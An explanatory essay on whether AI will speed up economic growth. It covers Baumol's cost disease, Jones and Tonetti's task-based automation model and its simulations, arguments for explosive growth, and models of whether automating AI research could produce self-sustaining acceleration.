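Productivity could rise much less across the whole economy than in the tasks AI does best, even if firms adopt AI as quickly as they adopted the personal computer. Work that machines can't do takes up more of people's time and money as everything else gets cheaper. By one estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023, yet growth stayed close to 2 per cent a year.

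### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet still takes four players and as much time as it did when the composer wrote it. Factory workers produce more each year, and their wages rise. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or musicians will take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and other work in which output per hour improves slowly.

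The disease can also slow growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 in factories and 50 in care homes, who each produce one unit a year. Factory productivity rises by 5 per cent a year, care doesn't improve, and people want equal amounts of both whatever they cost, so σ is zero. Output at first grows by about 2.5 per cent a year. After 50 years a factory worker makes 11.5 times as much, so the factories need only 8 workers and the other 92 provide care. Output is then 84 per cent higher than at the start but grows by only 0.4 per cent a year, and it can never exceed twice its starting level.

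Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

Automation also counteracts the disease, because it moves tasks from the slow group to the fast one and lets people concentrate on the rest. Suppose machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. If people are equally good at all tasks, the effective productivity of labour grows at a rate of

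x / (1 − σ).

With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 per cent growth. Steady automation can therefore produce steady growth, and a century of new machines need not have made growth accelerate. But if machines do all the work of producing both goods and ideas, human tasks no longer limit output, and growth can explode.

### A model of the economy as a set of tasks

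In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth and use the results to simulate future growth. They describe their work as preliminary. Jones also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

In their model, total output Y depends on the output Y_i of every task i:

Y = Z (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below one.

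The weights α_i say how important each task is, and Z covers general improvements. Machines (K_i) or people (L_i) can do each task:

Y_i = k_i K_i + l_i L_i,

where k_i and l_i are the productivity of machines and people at that task. A machine can thus replace a person completely within a task, but a surplus of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The same Michael Kremer who modelled world population also wrote a theory of them, which he named after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

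A firm hands a task to machines when they become cheaper than people. If machines improve gradually, the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm gains nothing at first. It gains later, because the machine keeps getting better much faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as

productivity growth = general and human improvement + s_K × (machine improvement − human improvement),

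where productivity means total factor productivity and s_K is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital.

They set σ at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so σ should be lower. That makes 0.3 a reasonable choice, though 0.2 or 0.5 would be hard to rule out.

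Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of private business income paid for the use of computers. This share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power kept growing enormously. A falling share is expected when σ is below one, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use grows. But if computers had been used for a fixed set of tasks and σ were 0.3, each doubling of their output relative to the whole economy's would have cut their share to a fifth. The much smaller decline suggests that firms kept finding new tasks for computers, so it is weak evidence about the exact value of σ. The figures date from December 2024, so they also miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

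### Measuring automation with a language model

No official statistic records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that were needed throughout the period. It then estimated how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals.

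The average share of tasks automated across private business was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over an average of about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, that alone would raise the effective productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 per cent a year, so general improvements and people getting better at given tasks together added roughly nothing.

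The productivity figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti say a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The language model's answers are the weakest part of this evidence. The number of tasks depends on where one task ends and the next begins, and a model that lists "engine assembly" as one task could just as well split it into ten. The printed instructions for the car industry include a question about the share of farms that have automated a task, apparently left over from the study of agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error.

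If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. General improvements could then explain almost all productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti also lowered their estimate of the minimum lead across industries from about 5 points a year in the January 2026 version to about 3 in the March version.

### If automation had stopped in 1950

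Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity actually grew by 1.2 per cent a year, reaching about 2.4 times its 1950 level. Without further automation, productivity would have risen by only about 12 per cent in 73 years.

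If machines had improved without taking over new tasks, each improvement would have helped less than the last, because it would only have made the same few tasks cheaper while people did everything else as before. Capital's share of income, which was 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero.

The table gives the minimum loss in each sector for three values of σ.

| Sector | Automation frozen in | Actual productivity growth (% a year) | Growth lost, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
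|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987 | 1.8 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss of more than 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen. The losses since 1987 are smaller partly because they had less time to build up.

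The share of growth attributed to automation also depends on the definition. If only the moment when a task switches to machines counts, the share is zero. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts it at around half. The 87 per cent figure includes all the later improvement of machines on tasks they took over after 1950. It also rests on the assumption that machines would have improved just as fast if firms couldn't have used them for anything new, which is doubtful because engineers would have had less reason to improve them.

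The result supports Kurzweil's argument that new methods keep getting around old limits. It weakens his case for forecasting from computing power per dollar, because that measure captures only faster machines, which mattered much less than machines that could do something new.

### The gain from infinitely productive machines

To calculate how much AI could add to output if it became infinitely good at some tasks but couldn't do the others, let s be the share of total spending on the tasks it takes over. In the output equation, Y^((σ−1)/σ) is the sum of one term for those tasks and one for the rest. With competitive markets, each term's share of this sum equals its tasks' share of spending, so the two terms make up s and 1 − s of the sum.

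When σ is below one, the exponent is negative. As the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity, their term therefore shrinks to zero, leaving

Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) Y^((σ−1)/σ),

and so

Y_new / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, might account for a third, if it makes up half of all labour and labour earns two-thirds of income. The table shows what total output would be, as a multiple of its present size, if AI took over either one.

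| σ | Software free and unlimited (s = 2%) | Cognitive work free and unlimited (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would make the economy less than 1 per cent larger, and unlimited cognitive work would make it 19 per cent larger (Jones and Tonetti report 18 per cent). A 19 per cent gain spread over ten years would still add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, almost doubling it.

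However, the result is very sensitive to σ. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes an earlier version of the paper that used a σ of one-half and gave a gain of 50 per cent for the same change. When σ reaches one, the gain becomes infinite, because people can then do without any task if they have enough of another.

### What displaced workers do next

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, including which tasks labour and machines are used for, so the people whose work AI has taken over add nothing to the remaining tasks.

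This matters a great deal when AI takes over a lot of work. Imagine an economy in which people do all the tasks, every task takes the same amount of labour, and machines become infinitely good at 95 per cent of them. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of

20^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 3.6 times.

But if the displaced workers move to the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour. Output then rises a further 20-fold, or about 72-fold in total.

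In the example of cognitive work, the 19 per cent gain would rise to 48 per cent if the displaced half of the labour force did the other half's work equally well. It would reach 138 per cent if investors also doubled the stock of machines and buildings. An accountant would need at least several years to learn to rewire a house as well as an electrician, so the short-run gain is probably nearer the low end of this range.

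Workers can also shift their time within a job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model workers who, after a machine takes over some of their tasks, spend more time on the rest and so do them better. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, they earn more, and their jobs involve much more than reading scans.

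### Two simulations of the future

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Their research equation resembles Kremer's, except that the input is spending, not people:

dQ/dt = q R^λ Q^φ,

where Q is the stock of ideas and R is research spending, a fixed share of output. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the higher output pays for more research. The simulations let people and capital move freely between tasks, so they don't have the limitation of the simple formula.

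The first simulation continues the trends of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, a rate that doubles income about every seven years. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

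Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly higher growth in the first simulation. In the second, faster simulation, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 and is still rising. The fast simulation is a useful illustration of what very fast machine progress could do, but it begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, roughly twice what the United States has actually had.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). If total output grows 1 per cent faster, the extra ideas and capital eventually make income per person grow Φ per cent faster. With population growing at a rate n, steady growth in income per person is

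g = Φn / (1 − Φ).

In the first simulation Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1 per cent a year, so economic growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent. But the economy takes well over a century to get near that rate. If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite.

A Φ of 0.95 is very close to that threshold, and the published values are slightly inconsistent. Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ with a long-run capital share of 0.36, but their formula gives 0.36 only if σ is 0.2. At their stated value of 0.3, with everything else unchanged, the capital share is 0.41 and Φ is about 1.13. The model is therefore too imprecise to distinguish very fast growth from an explosion in the distant future.

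The slow start is more robust. A simple approximation puts the time until income becomes infinite at

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

This comes to almost four centuries at a Φ of 1.13 and initial growth of 2 per cent, and to about 22 years in the computer-like simulation, where Φ is 2.06. The full simulation takes about 40 years, because machines first have to take over the last essential tasks.

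Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three times. In one run machines eventually do everything, in another the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks. Weak links cap growth only in the third run, where it ends up at 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the slow simulation the three runs look almost identical for 75 years. Economic statistics could therefore look the same for most of this century whether weak links will delay rapid growth or prevent it.

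### The case for explosive growth

Other economists and forecasters think that machines could do all essential work much sooner. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy argued that AI could plausibly cause explosive growth this century, meaning that world output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times its recent rate. His main reason was that machines able to do human work would restore the feedback that Kremer and Roodman found in history.

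Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argued that the supply of AI workers could grow very quickly and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself greatly increase output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident that it will happen.

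Full automation isn't quite enough by itself. When machines do all the work, the economy grows as fast as its stock of capital:

growth = investment share × (output / capital) − depreciation.

Jones and Tonetti put today's investment share at 20 per cent of output, capital at 2.5 years of output, and depreciation at 5 per cent a year, which gives growth of 3 per cent a year. To reach 30 per cent with the same investment share, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than four times as much output as it does now. If owners reinvested 60 per cent of output, each dollar would have to produce only about 50 per cent more. Both seem possible with machines that can run factories, design better machines and work around the clock. But growth of 30 per cent also depends on what the machines cost and how much of their output people choose to consume.

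Forecasts for the near future are far lower. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. Both these estimates and the higher ones could be right, because these cover AI's effect on existing tasks within ten years, whereas Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, considers what happens once AI can do nearly all of those tasks.

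### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, who had measured the falling cost of computing, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He reasoned that cheap computing could cause explosive growth only if it can replace other things easily enough (σ above one). If so, spending should shift towards information technology as it gets cheaper, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

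More recent figures are also mixed. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 100 per cent in about 2170. Computers' share of income fell between 2000 and 2023.

However, the capital-share test can miss an acceleration in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, growth accelerates while capital's share stays below 40 per cent. Better machines lower the share by making automated tasks cheaper, but newly automated tasks offset this by raising it. So growth can also accelerate when σ is below one, if firms keep automating. Productivity growth is a more direct sign, but it would reveal an explosion only after the acceleration had begun.

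### Will some essential tasks stay human?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably keep doing for several decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. The blog Bayesian Investor has an earlier forecast. Its author expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. At 30 per cent, output doubles about every two and a half years.

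He argues that σ hardly matters in this case, and this is true in the model. A low σ slows growth only while people do some of the essential work. If machines do all of it and keep improving, total output can grow as fast as the machines improve. He also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many different tasks.

His forecast therefore depends almost entirely on when general-purpose robots arrive. His evidence is mainly fast progress in software tasks and early demonstrations of robot dexterity, and he assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. This is weak evidence for a date only four years away. Firms would also have to build the robots. If they made 100,000 in 2030 and doubled production every year, the total would not pass 80 million, about half the number of American workers, until 2039. This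 delay is fixed in size, but it would take up nearly all of his ten years.

Bayesian Investor allows that dementia care and sport might not be automated, but says that such tasks aren't needed for growth. Under Baumol's argument, they could still slow measured growth, because statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it. If robots made food, houses and cars almost free while care still needed people, most spending would eventually go to care, and measured growth would slow to the pace at which care improves. Technology could then change the world more than the growth figures indicated. Kurzweil forecasts technological change, so slow measured growth alone would not prove him wrong.

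Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises several objections to the model itself. One is that new ideas in the model improve all machines in a fixed pattern, whereas in reality the largest reward comes from removing the bottleneck that is hardest to remove. The criticism is fair, and research aimed at weak links would speed up growth. But high rewards don't guarantee success. Drug companies have had strong reasons to find a good treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and builders have long had reason to raise productivity on building sites.

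Coey also doubts that research will work in the future as it did in the past. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, so that research gets much harder as ideas accumulate. If AI helped scientists search and combine earlier work, φ might rise. Raising it to −1, with everything else unchanged, would lift Φ in the slow simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, well past the threshold for an explosion. But if growth starts at 2 per cent, the explosion is still more than a century away under the simple approximation. For it to happen in the 2040s, AI would also have to raise growth quickly in the next few years.

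AI might do so, for example, by acting as a digital worker. Coey suggests treating AI as a third input alongside people and ordinary machines, because AI workers can multiply quickly in response to investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each task has its own difficulty, and machines take over tasks one at a time. This gradual automation brings no gain on the day a task switches to machines, but a system that could suddenly do thousands of office tasks at a tenth of the cost of people would bring a large one. The formula for cognitive work gives a rough idea of how far this could go before physical work became the limit.

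Coey's remaining objection is that Jones and Tonetti treat all research as one activity that draws on the output of the whole economy, so AI in their model improves only as fast as general research improves every kind of machine. They leave out the possibility that AI companies use their own systems to improve AI much faster than everything else.

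## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI could improve much faster than the rest of the economy, because AI companies can use each system to help build the next one. Better AI finds better algorithms, which make the next system better still. This is Kurzweil's feedback between tools and the people who make them, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or accountants to change how they work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the loop could compress years of progress into months.

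### Good's argument and its gap

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this argument assumes the better machine can also design a better one.

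But the improvements can shrink with each repetition. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. However many machines follow, none will be more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good assumed, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

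For the same reason, fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate events. Research is automatable when AI can make the same improvements as human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI ability grows ever faster even though nobody adds researchers or computers. If new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress will slow even in a fully automated laboratory. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, the successor might be only slightly better than the system that built it.

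### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers need half as much computation to train a model to a given level of ability. The research equation used for population and for the American economy applies here too:

dA/dt = q R^λ A^φ,

where q is a constant and R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems and the computation used for experiments. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is again below one if ideas get harder to find.

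To close the loop, suppose that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI ability by b per cent, and that a 1 per cent gain in ability raises research effort by a per cent. With everything else fixed, research effort is then proportional to A^(ab), so

dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + λab).

The growth rate of A rises over time if this exponent is above one. When φ is below one, that condition is the same as

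[λ / (1 − φ)] × a × b > 1.

The bracket measures the returns to research, a measures how strongly research effort responds to AI ability, and b measures how strongly AI ability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is below one, progress slows over time unless people keep adding researchers or computers. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's basic model.

Nobody can observe λ and φ directly, but a period of steady growth reveals the returns to research. The growth rate of A is q R^λ A^(φ−1). For this to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of research effort has to equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Therefore

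λ / (1 − φ) = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

For chip density the ratio was 35/7, or about five.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 study of language models. Research staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the returns to research are ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. On these figures, extra research effort has produced much less progress in AI than it did in chips.

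They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They treat each point as a proportional gain in ability and estimate b at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

One more point therefore takes about 15 per cent (1/6.5) more algorithmic efficiency. If returns to research are one, finding that improvement as quickly as the last one takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can keep accelerating progress only if each new point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

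The actual response is the least certain of the three numbers. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain for engineers. The best model they consider, Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's model from February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. At the threshold response, the gain over the same 16 points would have been about twelvefold.

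Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of 0.56, which is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. In the model, if people keep adding researchers and computers at a steady rate, a loop of this strength still eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as they would without it.

The calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

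| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |
| Productivity only doubled | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human work, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

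None of these alternatives is far-fetched. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the tenfold figure in February 2026, covering more of the training process than the older study did. In a survey by METR, a group that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. Their result is best read as weak evidence that the threshold had not been crossed on average since early 2025.

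They also suggest estimating the response from spending. By older figures from Epoch AI, one more point on the index is roughly equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI. If running those copies takes up half of a laboratory's research budget, a point adds about 7.5 to 15 per cent to research effort. To reach the threshold, AI workers would have to account for at least half the budget, and possibly all of it. Laboratories don't publish this share, but it may be growing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

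### If AI did all the research

With full automation, if running one AI researcher takes a fixed amount of computation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same computers can run. Then a × b is one, and the condition depends only on the returns to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

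Other estimates are lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. At that value, even fully automated research would slow down.

Ord says this calculation describes an explosion of labour, because the copies multiply without getting cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But counting copies can also overstate progress. It is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, yet Tadepalli notes that in the standard model some number of them could.

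Tadepalli separates how efficiently AI does research tasks from how many it can do, and finds that both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest, as bottlenecks do in the wider economy. The AI workforce doesn't grow if AI only learns more tasks, because the same computers are spread across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a logarithmic rate of 92 per cent a year and research staff at 86 per cent. This gives returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. For the range of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent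 of the research work still left to people. After adjusting for the part of this trend due to more training compute, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45.

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

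The high figure for the range of tasks is somewhat doubtful. At 60 per cent per doubling, three more years of the present trend would automate over 99.9 per cent of the remaining research work. METR's tasks have clear goals that a tester can check, but deciding what to investigate has no clear goal or obvious length.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be the most important bottleneck. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. If a million AI systems doing research share the computers that a thousand people used before, most may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

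How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if σ is below one, better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion only if φ is above one. With φ that high, a constant number of human researchers could cause one too. The history of chips and crops does not suggest that φ is above one.

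Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computation each laboratory used per employee as the rental price of chips fell relative to wages. Computation per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in this relative price, which puts σ at 2.58. On this estimate, a laboratory could make up for scarce computation with more or better researchers.

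Their other model counts experiments near the size of the best current systems. If a laboratory's research compute and its training runs both grow fourfold, it can run four times as many small tests but no more full-sized ones. Training runs grew so much that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even though computation became cheaper. Laboratories still shifted their spending towards computation, which suggests that hiring more researchers couldn't make up for running fewer of these experiments. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

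The data are too poor to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, and it means that once the second model controls for training compute, its σ depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Their error wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

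Chan, Tom Davidson and their colleagues suggest that better predictions from small experiments might offer a way around the bottleneck. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and further research might improve those predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this skill is fixed. If AI learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, a laboratory could run ten times as many on the same computers. But this would remove the bottleneck only if AI kept finding ways to make experiments smaller.

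### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments may be a poor way to identify the most valuable ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had made language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

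The researchers took a small modern model, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7 times. Including published estimates for the improvements the researchers didn't test brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000 times.

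Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger models. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the earlier standard, grows with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. In 2022 researchers also learned to balance model size and training data better, which again helped large models most. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

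The larger figures are extrapolated from test models with at most 29 million weights, while Llama 3.1 has about 14,000 times as many. A small error in the estimate of how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change the totals a lot.

If they are right, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from bigger computers, and a feedback loop running on a fixed set of computers would lose that part. A 76-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms improved only that fast once compute stopped growing, each point on the Epoch index would have to raise research effort by about 42 per cent, rather than 15. Ideas like the transformer are also hard to recognise in small tests, which supports Whitfill and Wu's second model.

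Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. With a fixed supply of computers, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that use it well, as university laboratories do now. A leading laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number of them, so another idea as good as the transformer could bring gains at once.

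### Better chips as part of the loop

AI can also help design and make chips. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out the general condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

Take software and hardware. Suppose that 1 per cent better software raises the speed of software improvement by 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent better hardware raises the speed of hardware improvement by 0.7 per cent. Both figures are below one, so each technology alone would slow down. They fall short by 0.2 and 0.3. Now suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either also raises the speed of improvement in the other by 0.3 per cent. The combination accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls:

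0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 > 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Chan and colleagues also report in the same paper that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. This weakens the argument from compute bottlenecks, because the supply of computation no longer has to stay fixed. But the hardware half of the feedback loop still moves only as fast as people can build factories and data centres.

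### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how far AI has automated its own research. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, however, because it rose far more than the number of releases on GitHub.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. In August Claude led 26 per cent of the work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted.

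Despite this rapid rise, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also published that month. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35-fold. AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, but it would have to cut the time they spend on that work by about a third to double the overall pace.

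AI may be starting to help with research decisions as well as coding. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices about what to do next in a project with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. This is some evidence against the view that research judgement will remain a human task, though choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

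### Tests of AI researchers

METR's test of AI agents on a real research problem suggests a more persistent limit. Volunteers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human work costs about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent speedup. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple-pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach. The result comes from a single run, and a better model might achieve larger speedups.

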